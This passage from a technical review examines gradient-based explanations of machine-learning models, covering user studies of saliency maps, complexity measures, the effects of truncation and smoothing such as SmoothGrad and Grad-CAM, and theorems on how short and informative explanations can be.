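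Next, they measured each map's visual complexity by how well it compressed as a JPEG file. Simpler maps were clearly more useful for huskies and wolves, but the result for leaves was inconclusive, and the fox maps were no more complex than the others. Complexity could be part of the problem, but it doesn't explain why every method failed on the foxes.

Colin and colleagues found a much stronger relationship when they measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked. The maps helped less when the regions were more alike. A map can show that the classifier relies on a fox's ears without showing whether it responds to their shape, colour or something else. Knowing where to look is not enough if both kinds of fox have similar ears. This explanation is plausible, but only three tasks support it. All the fox maps had high similarity scores, so something else about that task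 could have caused the failure.

### What the newer user studies add

The methods that Colin and colleagues compared differ in appearance as well as in faithfulness. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* that such comparisons can't isolate the effect of correctness. They criticize earlier studies by two other groups for the same reason. Nguyen and colleagues found no link between standard metrics and how well people and classifiers performed together. Kares and colleagues found that the best saliency method depended on whether they used metrics, task performance or people's own ratings to judge it.

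Their own experiment varied only correctness. Each of 200 participants saw wavy curves and predicted whether a simulated AI would label each one A or B. A particular peak meant A and a particular valley meant B, but the curves had other bumps of similar size. A heatmap either covered the right part of the curve completely or was shifted so that only 85, 70 or 55 percent of it overlapped. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback and then took a test of 20 without it.

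| Overlap with the right region | Average test accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. People did clearly worse with the two least correct heatmaps than with the fully correct one, while the difference between the 100 and 85 percent correct heatmaps was inconclusive. So a large loss of correctness does hurt understanding when researchers hold everything else fixed, even though differences in faithfulness between existing methods may not predict which one helps people more.

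Even fully correct heatmaps were not enough for many participants. Only 23 of the 51 people who saw them got at least 16 of the 20 test curves right, and only 12 of those 23 could name the pattern that the AI used. In this group and the others, some people described only the coloured areas, not the curve underneath. The task was easier than reading an image gradient, because there was one simple rule and one region to look at, and participants had practised with feedback.

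People were also poor judges of their own understanding. In the group with 55 percent overlap, average accuracy was barely above chance, yet 37 percent agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59 percent in the group with fully correct heatmaps. A survey asking whether an explanation is clear could therefore be misleading.

This experiment is limited evidence about gradients. Baer and colleagues did not use a real model, and every group had a heatmap, so we don't know how people would have done without one. Much like the fox maps, the heatmap also showed where to look but not whether a peak or a valley was there.

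A more basic limitation is that the experiments on apartments, images and curves didn't test counterfactual simulation, in which a person sees an input, the model's output and an explanation, then predicts what the model will do after the input changes. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes this from forward simulation, in which a person predicts the output from an input and its explanation. Gradients are better suited to counterfactual simulation, at least for small changes. The experiments may therefore understate what people can do with a short gradient, but they give no reason to expect that people could read a long one.

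User studies are slow and expensive, so researchers have started to use language models in place of human participants. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these simulators can bypass the explanations they are meant to test. If a simulator can predict the output from the input alone, its success can't be used to judge the explanation. Even a simulator that did use the explanation would be a poor test of readability, because a language model can process thousands of numbers that no person would read.

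### Agreement with human reasons is something else

Another way to avoid a user study is to check whether an explanation picks out the same words that people give as their reasons. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, compared this agreement with faithfulness. To measure faithfulness, they kept only the 20 percent of tokens (words or pieces of words) that an attribution method ranked highest, and measured how much of the model's score was left. They then repeated this with 50 random sets of the same size. The method's "win rate" is how often its tokens preserved more of the score than a random set did.

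Basu and Chakraborty also studied three language models that judged how two sentences are logically related. They measured how much the chosen tokens overlapped with words that people had marked as justifying an answer. Across attention and gradient attributions, the correlation between this overlap and win rate ranged from −0.018 to 0.033, and no correlation was statistically significant.

The lack of correlation may arise because a model can reach an answer for reasons that no person would give. The measure of faithfulness may also have been too unstable to reveal a weak relationship. For a fourth model on the same task, attention's win rate was 86.4 percent when Basu and Chakraborty deleted the other tokens, but 42.6 percent when they replaced those tokens with text from other examples.

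Agreement with human reasons is different from readability, and nobody in this analysis had to read or use an explanation. A reader would understand a large entry for postcode in the lender's model at once, even if they strongly disagreed with it. A map may also highlight the same ears that a zoologist would point to and still leave people unable to predict the classifier's choice.

One of Basu and Chakraborty's examples shows that an explanation can be easy to read and still do badly on the other properties. For a film review containing the words "gorgeous, witty, seductive", one model's gradient ranked the word "a" highest. This doesn't match any human account of why the review is positive, and the explanation had a win rate of zero. The gradient may still have been calculated correctly, because it describes the effect of small changes, while the test removes or replaces about four-fifths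 of the text.

### Measuring complexity without people

Two simple measures of complexity need no participants. One is the number of entries that are not zero. The other is entropy, which measures how evenly the attributions are spread. To calculate it, ignore the signs and divide each entry by the total to get its share, pᵢ:

pᵢ = |aᵢ| / (|a₁| + … + |a_d|)

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + … + p_d log₂ p_d)

Entries of zero contribute nothing. The lender's original gradient is (2, −3, 1, −10), and the absolute values add up to 16, so the shares are 0.125, 0.1875, 0.0625 and 0.625. The entropy is

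H ≈ 0.375 + 0.453 + 0.250 + 0.424 ≈ 1.50 bits

Raising 2 to this power gives about 2.8, so the list is about as spread out as one with 2.8 equally large entries. The table compares this list with three others.

| List | Nonzero entries | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Lender's gradient (2, −3, 1, −10) | 4 | 1.50 |
| Same gradient, income in single units (0.002, −3, 1, −10) | 4 | 1.10 |
| Four equal entries (4, 4, 4, 4) | 4 | 2.00 |
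| One entry (0, 0, 0, −10) | 1 | 0 |

The count of nonzero entries treats an entry of 0.002 the same as one of −10. In a network where hardly any derivative is exactly zero, the count will be close to the length of the input and provide little other information. Entropy takes size into account, but it depends on the units. Measuring income in single units instead of thousands lowers the entropy from 1.50 to 1.10, although the model is the same and no easier to understand. Multiplying each entry by the distance from a baseline removes this dependence on units, but the result then depends on the choice of baseline.

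Neither measure accounts for layout. If someone shuffled the pixels of a saliency map at random, the count and the entropy would stay the same, but a clear outline of a bird would turn into noise. JPEG compression can detect this difference, as can measures of spatial frequency, which is how quickly a map varies from place to place.

The most serious thing both measures leave out is whether the entries mean anything to the reader. If the lender relabelled its four features "component 1" to "component 4", neither measure would change, but an applicant could no longer use the list. Lipton has a separate requirement for this, called decomposability, under which each input, parameter and calculation must have its own intuitive explanation. He notes that it rules out some models with anonymous or heavily engineered features, even when the features are few. Researchers who replace pixels with learned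 concepts are trying to meet this requirement as well as shorten the list.

Readers can misunderstand a feature's weight even when its label is familiar. In Lipton's example, a linear model of flu risk may give vaccination a positive or negative weight, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or a weak immune system. The eight-feature apartment model similarly had a negative weight on the total number of rooms, because it also counted bedrooms and bathrooms separately. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that participants may have found this confusing or taken it for an error, although the weight was exactly what the model used.

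## What is lost when the gradient is cut down or smoothed?

People usually make a gradient easier to read by truncating or smoothing it. Truncation keeps only the k largest entries. Smoothing averages the gradient over nearby inputs or larger regions of the picture, so the map looks less grainy. How much each method loses depends on the gradient and on the changes a reader wants to predict.

### The error from hidden entries

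Write gᵢ for the gradient's entry for feature i, and δᵢ for the change in that feature. Someone with a truncated list can add up gᵢδᵢ only for the entries they see, so their prediction differs from the full gradient's by the sum of gᵢδᵢ over the hidden features. If no feature moves by more than ε, then

|error from hidden entries| ≤ ε × (sum of |gᵢ| over the hidden features)

The error reaches this limit when every hidden feature changes by the full ε and all the changes push the score in the same direction. This error adds to the error from curvature, which also affects the full gradient.

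Changes are rarely so well coordinated. Suppose instead that the features change at random and independently, with an average change of zero and the same variance σ². The predicted change in the score then has variance σ²(g₁² + … + g_d²), and the shown entries account for this share of it:

share = (sum of gᵢ² over the shown features) / (sum of gᵢ² over all features)

The denominator is the squared length of the gradient. For the lender's original model, the gradient is (2, −3, 1, −10) and its squared length is 114. An explanation that shows only the −10 for missed payments covers 100/114, or 88 percent, of the variance. But if each of the three hidden features changes by one unit, together they can move the score by up to 6 points, compared with 10 points for a missed payment.

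### Ten entries out of 150,528

The same calculation gives a much worse result for a picture whose gradient has no dominant pixels. Suppose the 150,528 entries are independent draws from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of zero. The table gives the share of the variance that the largest entries carry, and compares the typical (root-mean-square) error from the hidden entries with the typical size of the whole predicted change.

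| Entries shown | Share of all entries | Share of variance | Typical error relative to typical change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.007% | 0.12% | 99.9% |
| 1,505 | 1% | 8.4% | 96% |
| 7,526 | 5% | 28% | 85% |
| About 67,000 | 44% | 90% | 32% |
| About 111,000 | 73% | 99% | 10% |

The ten largest entries are each about four times the size of a typical one, but ten are too few to account for much of the variance. Even in the 90 percent row, the missing tenth of the variance leaves a typical error of almost a third of the typical change.

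Now suppose that ten entries are 100 and the other 150,518 are either 0.1 or −0.1. If the features change randomly and independently, the top ten account for 98.5 percent of the variance, so a ten-line explanation loses very little. But it can fail badly when the changes are coordinated. If every feature may move by 0.01, the ten shown can change the score by up to 10, and the hidden ones by up to 150. An adversarial example, a picture altered almost invisibly to fool a classifier, can exploit many small effects in this way.

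In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) found that a few pixels have much larger gradients than the average. They capped the values at the 99th percentile because the maps could otherwise come out almost entirely black. But a few outliers don't make truncation safe. Ten entries, each 20 times as large as a typical one, would account for only 2.6 percent of the variance. To account for half of it, each would have to be about 123 times as large as a typical entry.

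These shares also assume that pixels change independently, which is rarely true of edits that people care about. Suppose two neighbouring pixels have gradient entries of 5 and −4. Brightening both by 0.1 should raise the score by 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, but a reader who sees only the larger entry would predict 0.5, which is further off than predicting no change. Keeping only the largest entries can therefore give a worse prediction than keeping none.

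### How SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM work

SmoothGrad leaves the list at its full length but changes the numbers in it. It makes n copies of the picture, adds different random noise to each copy, computes the gradient for each one and averages the results:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) × [∇f(x + ξ₁) + … + ∇f(x + ξₙ)]

Each ξⱼ contains one random number per input feature, drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. On the image classifier Inception v3, Smilkov and colleagues liked the maps best when σ was 10 to 20 percent of the range of pixel values, and they saw little change after about 50 copies.

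"SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise" gives two possible explanations for the noise in the original gradient maps. The scattered pixels might be central to the classifier's decision, or the noise might come from "essentially meaningless local variations" in the derivatives. The paper investigates by changing an image's pixel values slightly in a random direction. The image looked the same to a person and the classifier still labelled it correctly, but the derivatives for a single pixel varied widely, even relative to the largest entry in the gradient.

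Smilkov and colleagues judged the results mostly by eye. In a random sample of 200 images, they found SmoothGrad's maps consistently more coherent than those of plain gradients or integrated gradients. But a coherent map can still misrepresent the classifier, and they acknowledge that there is no ground truth for a quantitative evaluation.

Grad-CAM loses more detail. It uses one of the network's convolutional layers, which contains many feature maps, each a coarse grid recording how strongly one learned pattern appears at each position. Buono, Mashhadi and colleagues (2024), in *Expected Grad-CAM*, set out the calculation, in which Aₖ(p) is the value of feature map k at position p, and the grid has m positions:

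wₖ = (1/m) × (sum over p of ∂f/∂Aₖ(p))

map(p) = ReLU(w₁A₁(p) + w₂A₂(p) + …)

The first step gives each feature map one weight, which is its average derivative. The second adds up the weighted feature maps and replaces negative totals with zero. Interpolation then enlarges the resulting grid to the size of the picture. In ResNet50, the last convolutional layer has a 7 × 7 grid for a 224 × 224 picture, so the whole map comes from 49 numbers.

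Grad-CAM discards information at every step. It averages the derivatives over each feature map, so a map whose derivative is 1 at half of the positions and −1 at the others gets a weight of zero and disappears from the explanation. The ReLU then removes regions that count against the class. The result is a product of weights and activations, not a rate of change for any pixel, so a reader can't multiply it by a change in the picture to predict the new score. Buono and colleagues add that Grad-CAM has the same saturation problem as ordinary gradients, because its weights come from them.

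Despite all this, Grad-CAM gave the largest benefit of any method in Colin and colleagues' task with huskies and wolves.

### Is the grain in a gradient real?

Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* that the grain in a gradient reflects how the network works, and that smoothing it away makes an explanation less faithful. They measure both complexity and faithfulness in terms of frequency.

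To measure how grainy a map is, they split it into waves of different spatial frequencies, from slow changes across the whole map to flicker between neighbouring pixels. If S(ω) is the share of the map's power at frequency ω, the expected frequency is the average:

EF = ∫ ω S(ω) dω

For example, a map with half of its power at frequency 2 and half at frequency 10 has an expected frequency of 6. Removing the power at frequency 10 would lower the expected frequency to 2. Mehrpanah and colleagues convert each map's entries to ranks before calculating the expected frequency, so the result doesn't depend on how much larger one entry is than the next.

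To measure faithfulness, they treat a smoothed map as the gradient of a surrogate, a smoother function f̃ that the explanation describes in place of the model f. The explanation gap is the squared difference between the two gradients, added up over the training data:

G(f, f̃) = ∫ ‖∇f(x) − ∇f̃(x)‖² dx

For most methods, nobody can write down the surrogate, so the paper uses a substitute measure of the gap, the absolute difference between the map's expected frequency and that of the raw gradient. All the gaps it reports are measured this way.

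The argument that the gradient's grain is real starts from how differentiation affects waves. The derivative of a sin(ωx) is aω cos(ωx), so a ripple's effect on the gradient grows with its frequency. Tiny but rapid ripples in a model's output can therefore dominate its gradient. By contrast, averaging over Gaussian noise multiplies each wave by exp(−σ²ω²/2), which almost eliminates the fastest ones.

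High frequencies in a network's function are ripples in its output as pixel values change, while the grain in a gradient map is a pattern across neighbouring pixels. Mehrpanah and colleagues give a theorem that relates the two for data such as images, in which neighbouring features are strongly correlated. The proof replaces the network with a simpler mathematical approximation and considers one training image at a time, and they advise caution in applying it. Their experiments also support the theorem, since networks trained with smoother versions of ReLU had less grainy gradients on four image datasets.

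The table gives Mehrpanah and colleagues' results for seven methods, averaged over 1,000 images. The first network is a small ReLU network trained on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of the ImageNet collection. The other two, ResNet50 and the vision transformer ViT-B16, are larger and were trained on ImageNet. Each cell gives the expected frequency, followed by the gap, in their units.

| Method | ReLU network | ResNet50 | ViT-B16 |
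|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 0.390, gap 0 | 0.263, gap 0 | 0.222, gap 0 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286, gap 0.104 | 0.247, gap 0.017 | 0.221, gap 0.001 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.396, gap 0.007 | 0.253, gap 0.010 | 0.221, gap 0.001 |
| Guided backpropagation (drops negative signals) | 0.300, gap 0.090 | 0.294, gap 0.031 | 0.222, gap 0 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.394, gap 0.005 | 0.254, gap 0.009 | 0.224, gap 0.003 |
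| Grad-CAM | 0.293, gap 0.097 | 0.133, gap 0.130 | 0.181, gap 0.041 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation (passes the score back by fixed rules) | 0.394, gap 0.005 | 0.282, gap 0.019 | Undefined |

SmoothGrad lowered the expected frequency by about 27 percent on the small network, 6 percent on ResNet50 and less than 1 percent on the transformer. Grad-CAM lowered it by 25, 49 and 18 percent, respectively, so the effect of smoothing depends heavily on the network. Guided backpropagation had the opposite effect on ResNet50, making its maps grainier than the raw gradient, which also counts as a gap.

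### A gap that is zero by definition

The table's apparent trade-off between smoothness and faithfulness follows from how the gap is calculated. For any map smoother than the raw gradient, the expected frequency and the gap must add up to the raw gradient's expected frequency. On the small network, the sum is 0.286 + 0.104 = 0.390 for SmoothGrad and 0.293 + 0.097 = 0.390 for Grad-CAM. Any smoother map must therefore have a gap under this measure, regardless of what it shows about the model.

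The gap can also miss serious errors. Flipping a gradient map from left to right would assign importance to the wrong pixels but leave the map's expected frequency unchanged, so the gap would be zero. Mehrpanah and colleagues consider the measure's insensitivity to shifts and rotations an advantage, which makes sense for measuring grain but not for checking whether an explanation highlights the right place.

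Mehrpanah and colleagues justify the stand-in with a scaling argument. In an appendix, they assume a particular form for the network's frequency spectrum and find that the original gap and the stand-in grow or shrink at the same rate when one parameter becomes very large or very small. This is a reason to expect the two to be related in extreme cases, but it doesn't establish that they rank real explanation methods in the same order.

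The original definition avoids the problem with the flipped map because it compares the gradients entry by entry. But, as Mehrpanah and colleagues point out, it automatically gives the raw gradient a gap of zero, since the raw gradient has no surrogate. The definition measures how far an explanation is from the raw gradient, so it can't test whether the raw gradient is the most faithful description. Testing that requires comparing predictions with what the model does.

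### Small changes and large ones

A model with one input is enough to show why the answer can go either way:

f(x) = 2x + 0.05 sin(100x)

The output rises with a slope of 2, plus a small, fast ripple. The gradient is 2 + 5 cos(100x), which is 7 at x = 0. SmoothGrad with σ = 0.1 and many noisy copies gives 2 + 5e⁻⁵⁰ there, which is almost exactly 2. The table compares the two values' predictions of the output as x increases from 0.

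| Increase in x | Actual change in output | Gradient's prediction | SmoothGrad's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.002 |
| 0.01 | 0.062 | 0.070 | 0.020 |
| 0.1 | 0.173 | 0.700 | 0.200 |
| 0.5 | 0.987 | 3.500 | 1.000 |

The gradient does better for the two smaller changes and SmoothGrad for the two larger ones. The squared difference between the gradients averages 12.5, so the explanation gap is large by the original definition. It is large because the ripple is steep, but the ripple is only 0.05 high, and the outputs of the model and its surrogate never differ by more than that.

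SmoothGrad's advantage for larger changes is not peculiar to this example. With unlimited copies, a SmoothGrad map is the exact gradient of a different function, the model's average output over noisy versions of the input. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, proved that it is also the best linear fit to the model's outputs on those noisy inputs. The proof is short. Suppose we want the list of numbers w that best predicts the effect of random Gaussian changes ξ, by making the average of this squared error as small as possible:

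(f(x + ξ) − f(x) − w·ξ)²

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives σ²w = E[ξ f(x + ξ)], where E is the average over the noise ξ. The right-hand side equals σ²E[∇f(x + ξ)] by Stein's lemma, so w = E[∇f(x + ξ)], which is SmoothGrad.

If the changes of interest are Gaussian with standard deviation σ, no list of the same length, including the raw gradient, has a smaller average squared error than SmoothGrad. In the one-input example with σ = 0.1, the typical error is about 0.50 for the raw gradient and 0.035 for SmoothGrad. If σ is 0.001, SmoothGrad's slope is about 6.98, almost the same as the gradient's, because the noise is too narrow to span the ripple.

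Agarwal and colleagues also found that adding more noise makes a SmoothGrad map more stable. Their bound on how fast the map can change from one input to the next is inversely proportional to the noise level σ, so doubling σ halves the bound. A reader can therefore apply one map to a wider range of similar inputs, but the map still has just as many entries to read.

The guarantee has practical limits. With 50 copies, averaging shrinks independent random fluctuations only by a factor of about seven, so a typical map is a noisy estimate of the ideal one. The added noise also creates impossible pictures, and the best fit to a classifier's behaviour on those may not be the best fit on real ones. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, for example, half of the noisy versions of a black pixel are below 0. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes some of the noise that remains in SmoothGrad maps, up to about 12.6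 percent, to such out-of-bounds samples.

### Faithful to which changes?

One way to avoid this ambiguity is to say which changes an explanation should predict before measuring its faithfulness. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define infidelity for a chosen distribution of changes. If I is a random change that someone subtracts from the input, and Φ is the explanation, then

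infidelity = E[(I·Φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

The first term is the predicted fall in the score and the second is the actual fall. Yeh and colleagues prove that the raw gradient is the best explanation when the changes affect one feature at a time and shrink towards zero. For larger changes, the best explanation is a weighted average of the gradients along the paths between the original input and the changed ones. They also show that moderate smoothing can lower infidelity. Too much smoothing defeats the purpose, because the most stable explanation is a constant one, which contains no information about the input.

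Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, apply the same idea to eight popular methods. They show that each method fits a simple linear model to the original model over a neighbourhood, meaning a distribution of changed inputs. The methods differ in which neighbourhood they use and how they measure error. In this framework, SmoothGrad minimises the average squared difference between its entries and the model's gradients over a Gaussian neighbourhood, and it becomes the raw gradient as that neighbourhood shrinks to a point.

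This explains why SmoothGrad appears unfaithful in Mehrpanah and colleagues' analysis. They also use squared differences between gradients, but they compare each map with the gradient at the original input, so no map can score better than the raw gradient. If the comparison is averaged over a Gaussian neighbourhood instead, SmoothGrad gets the best possible score. Neither calculation shows which neighbourhood a reader should care about.

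Han and colleagues prove a "no free lunch" theorem: an explanation with a small error in one neighbourhood must have a large error in some other one. That error is at least as large as the smallest worst-case error that any simple model of the same kind could achieve over all inputs. To prove this, they take the input where the explanation does worst and build a neighbourhood that extends far enough to include it. No user may ever ask about that input, so the theorem is a weaker warning than its name suggests. It also isn't a problem for explanations of the lender's original model, because that model is linear and a linear explanation can match it everywhere.

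Their experiments are more informative about ordinary use. They trained a network to predict life expectancy from 20 features of a country, such as its health spending and immunisation rates. For 100 test cases, they changed the features that each explanation method ranked as least important. When they set those features to zero, LIME, Occlusion, integrated gradients and similar methods identified the unimportant features best. When they added random noise instead, SmoothGrad and the raw gradient did best. The same explanation can therefore pass or fail a faithfulness test depending on how the researcher changes the input.

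The experiment is weaker evidence on whether smoothing improves on the raw gradient, because the network may have been so close to linear that smoothing had little to remove. It had only three hidden layers of eight units, and its squared error on the test data was 16 percent lower than a linear regression's.

The noise that Smilkov and colleagues recommend changes a picture substantially. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and σ = 0.15, the noise has an average squared length of 150,528 × 0.0225, or about 3,387, almost twice the 1,875 for blacking out the grey patch of 50 × 50 pixels described earlier. But an explanation that is ideal for faint static over the whole picture may poorly predict the effect of a missing patch. Yeh and colleagues suggest choosing explanations that minimise infidelity when square patches are removed. They argue that removing scattered pixels means little, because the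 surrounding pixels still carry nearly the same information.

Smoothing removes the information that someone worried about adversarial examples needs. In the one-input example, increasing the input by 0.01 raises the output by 0.062, about three times what SmoothGrad predicts. An attacker who knew the raw gradient could exploit that difference, which a defender who had seen only the smoothed slope would not expect. But the raw gradient can mislead someone asking what would happen if the whole picture became noisier, because the ripples it describes may average out.

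Han and colleagues outline a method, SparseSmoothGrad, that combines smoothing and truncation by adding a penalty for each nonzero entry. They write that it has no closed-form solution, but with their linear model and gradient-matching loss, each entry can be chosen separately. The best choice is to keep the SmoothGrad value if its square exceeds the penalty and set it to zero otherwise. This produces a truncated SmoothGrad map, whose hidden entries cause the same errors as before. If the smoothed entries followed a bell curve, a reader would still need about 67,000 of them to cover 90 percent of the variance in the smoothed prediction.

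## What do the theorems on short and faithful explanations prove?

Truncation and smoothing are only two ways to shorten a gradient, and another method might lose less, so researchers have tried to prove limits that apply to any method. The four results below set such limits, but none shows that a trained network can't have an explanation that is both short and faithful. Each depends on assumptions about the model, its task or its training data.

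### When a gradient rules out too little

If someone asks why the lender's model gave a score of 65, "because the score was 65" is a true answer that teaches them nothing. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) use this kind of tautology to argue that faithfulness isn't enough, and they ask how far an explanation narrows down what the model could be.

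Suppose a reader already knows that the model belongs to some class of functions, and has seen its output at an input x₀. Günther and colleagues compare two sets:

- **Before the explanation:** every function in the class that gives the same output at x₀.
- **After the explanation:** only those functions that would also have received the same explanation.

They call an explanation informative if the second set has a lower Rademacher complexity than the first. Rademacher complexity measures how well a set of functions can fit random labels. To calculate it, draw n random inputs z₁ to zₙ, flip a coin to give each one a label sⱼ of +1 or −1, and find the function g in the set that fits the labels best. The complexity is the average of this best fit over many draws:

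R = E[max over g of (1/n) × (s₁g(z₁) + … + sₙg(zₙ))]

A set of one function has complexity 0, because coin flips agree with the function as often as they disagree, on average. If the outputs lie between −1 and 1 and the set can match any labels, the complexity is 1.

Suppose the reader knows that a model with one input between −1 and 1 is a straight line through the origin with a slope between −1 and 1. For one random input z, the best-fitting line has a slope of 1 or −1 and scores |z|. If all inputs are equally likely, this score averages ½, which is the complexity. The gradient reveals the slope, so only one line remains and the complexity falls to zero. Günther and colleagues prove that the complexity also falls to zero with any number of features, because the gradient and one output identify a linear model completely.

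Now suppose the model may stray from a straight line by up to 0.01, as long as it remains differentiable. The complexity is 0.52 both before and after the explanation. The gradient rules out nearly every function in the set, but for each one it rules out, another remains that differs only in a tiny neighbourhood of x₀. The gradient at a point can therefore be a poor guide to the overall trend, as in the rippled model 2x + 0.05 sin(100x) from the previous section, whose slope is 7 at zero but about 2 overall.

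The proof for the class of all differentiable functions with outputs between −1 and 1 uses the same idea:

1. Take any function g that has the right output at x₀ but possibly the wrong gradient.
2. Draw a ball around x₀ that is small enough to contain none of the random inputs. This is almost always possible, because a random input has no chance of landing exactly on x₀.
3. Replace g by the real model f in the inner half of the ball, leave g alone outside the ball, and join the two smoothly in between.

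The new function has the same gradient as f at x₀ and fits the random labels exactly as well as g. So the best possible fit doesn't change, and neither does the complexity.

This is consistent with the first-order expansion, which is still accurate for small enough changes, but the reader doesn't know how small the changes must be.

### What makes a gradient informative again

Limiting how steep the model can be does not solve the problem, because a tiny ripple can still change the gradient at x₀. Günther and colleagues show that a gradient becomes informative if the curvature is also limited, by the L of the earlier error bound. Functions that share a gradient at x₀ must then behave alike nearby, so if the gradient points uphill in some direction, they all rise for at least a short distance that way. If the random inputs happen to fall there with labels of −1, these functions fit badly,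 while a function with the opposite gradient fits well.

That distance can be very short. If the slope at x₀ is g, the output is certain to rise only for steps smaller than 2|g|/L. The rippled model has a slope of 7 and a curvature of up to L = 500, so a rise is certain only for steps smaller than 0.028.

A developer who can't promise low curvature everywhere can still promise it locally. Günther and colleagues supplement the gradient with two numbers, a radius r and a limit on the curvature within that radius, and prove that the combination is informative even if the model is highly curved elsewhere. For the lender's model with a penalty that grows with income, a reader who knows the limit can apply the error bound of 2.125 to the earlier predicted change of −3 and conclude that the score will fall by between 0.9 and 5.1 points.

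In an appendix, they also prove that an explanation giving only the size and position of the gradient's largest entry is informative for linear functions. For the lender's original model, this explanation would be "10, missed payments", from which a reader can also infer that the other three weights are between -10 and 10.

The table compares these cases for a model with d features.

| What the reader already knows | Explanation | Numbers in it | Informative? |
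|---|---|---|---|
| The model is linear | Full gradient | d | Yes |
| The model is linear | Size and position of the largest entry | 2 | Yes |
| The model is differentiable and nearly linear | Full gradient | d | No |
| The model is differentiable | Full gradient | d | No |
| Its steepness is limited | Full gradient | d | No |
| Its steepness is limited | Full gradient, radius and local curvature limit | d + 2 | Yes |
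| Its steepness and curvature are limited | Full gradient | d | Yes |

Length and informativeness are therefore separate problems. Two numbers can be informative about one model when 150,528 exact numbers are not informative about another. Shortening a list to ten entries doesn't help a reader who doesn't know how far the entries apply. A list that is too long to read can still become far more useful when two numbers are added to it.

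Some short explanations are informative even when the reader knows almost nothing about the model. One is the nearest input that the model classifies differently, because every closer input must then get the same label as the original. But Günther and colleagues point out that practical programs search for some nearby input with a different label and can't guarantee that it is the nearest. Without that guarantee, the explanation is again uninformative about large classes of functions.

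Oddly, this definition implies that no explanation can give new information to someone who has a network's weights, because they already know exactly which function it is. Yet engineers with all the weights still compute gradients, because they can't work out the model's behaviour by looking at the weights. The framework measures what follows logically from an explanation, not what a person could work out from it. Günther and colleagues acknowledge this and present informativeness as necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation.

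The theorems also don't measure how informative an explanation is. Any drop in complexity counts, even if the gradient is a reliable guide only over a distance too small to matter. This makes it hard to assess the practical conclusion drawn from them, that current explanations of single decisions are probably unsuitable for auditing under the European Union's AI Act unless the developer vouches that the model is simple or that the explanation is locally stable. That seems right for an auditor who knows only that the model is differentiable. An auditor who knows more might learn something from a gradient, but the theorems don't show how much.

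### Counting the bits in a gradient

The minimum length of an exact explanation is easiest to work out for a linear model. Suppose the model has d weights, each of which can independently take any of 2ᵇ values, so there are 2^(d×b) possible models. Each needs a different explanation, or a reader could not tell which model it described. There are only 2^(k+1) − 1 strings of at most k bits, so if every model is to have an explanation of at most k bits, k must be at least d × b. Some models can have shorter explanations, but fewer than 1 in 500 can have one at least ten bits shorter than d × b.

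For a 224 × 224 colour picture with 8 bits per weight, that is 1,204,224 bits. At 7 bits per character, this is about 172,000 characters of text, or nearly 29,000 words. No notation can avoid this, because the argument assumes nothing about what the strings look like.

It does assume that the weights are independent. If they follow a pattern, an explanation can describe that pattern instead of each weight. The table gives the approximate number of bits for several patterns, excluding the short description of the pattern itself.

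| Weights | Bits |
|---|---|
| All independent | 1,204,224 |
| Equal within each block of 16 × 16 pixels, separately for each colour | 4,704 |
| Zero except for ten of them | 260 |
| All equal | 8 |

Even an explanation that allows some error must be long if the gradient's entries are independent draws from a bell curve, as in the earlier example. According to Claude Shannon's rate–distortion theory, which deals with compression that loses some detail, capturing 90 percent of the variance takes an average of at least ½ log₂ 10, or about 1.66, bits per entry. That is about 250,000 bits for the whole picture, whatever the method. A short summary of such a gradient therefore fails mainly because the gradient contains too much unrelated detail, rather than because the summary is truncated.

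### Short programs and the errors they must make

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) extends this kind of reasoning to any function a computer can calculate. It uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes a function. Switching programming languages changes this length by at most a constant, because one can always add a translator to the program. No general procedure can find the shortest program, so Kolmogorov complexity is mainly useful in proofs.

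Rao treats every explanation as a surrogate g for the model f. He proves that if the Kolmogorov complexity of g, K(g), is smaller than K(f) by more than a constant, then g and f must give different outputs for at least one input. If g matched f everywhere, the shortest program for g would also compute f, so K(f) could be no larger than K(g).

This follows almost directly from the definitions, and it guarantees only that there is at least one error, which could be on an image of pure static that the classifier will never be given in practice. Rao also gives a lower bound on the size of the largest error: the smallest possible difference between two different outputs. For a classifier, this means only that at least one label is wrong, and for a model with a continuous score the bound is zero, because two scores can be arbitrarily close.

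Rao also treats Kolmogorov complexity as "the minimal cognitive resources needed to understand the function's behavior". This seems wrong. A program of a few lines can generate 150,528 weights that look like noise from a single starting number, so the weights would have a very low Kolmogorov complexity. Someone could read the program in a minute and still not know which parts of a picture raise the score without running it and looking through the results. Proving that no short program exists is a strong result because it also rules out a short, readable explanation, but finding a short program doesn't show that a readable explanation exists.

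### How fast does the length grow?

Rao's more ambitious results describe how an explanation's length grows with the number of features. Suppose each of d features runs from 0 to 1, the output changes by at most G per unit of distance, and the explanation may be wrong by at most τ. Rao divides the space of inputs into boxes and stores one output for each. Each box must be small enough that the output stays within τ of the stored value, which takes G√d/(2τ) intervals along each feature, rounded up. With G = 1 and τ = 0.1, that makes 64 boxes for two features, 10,000 for four and about 1.1 trillion for ten.

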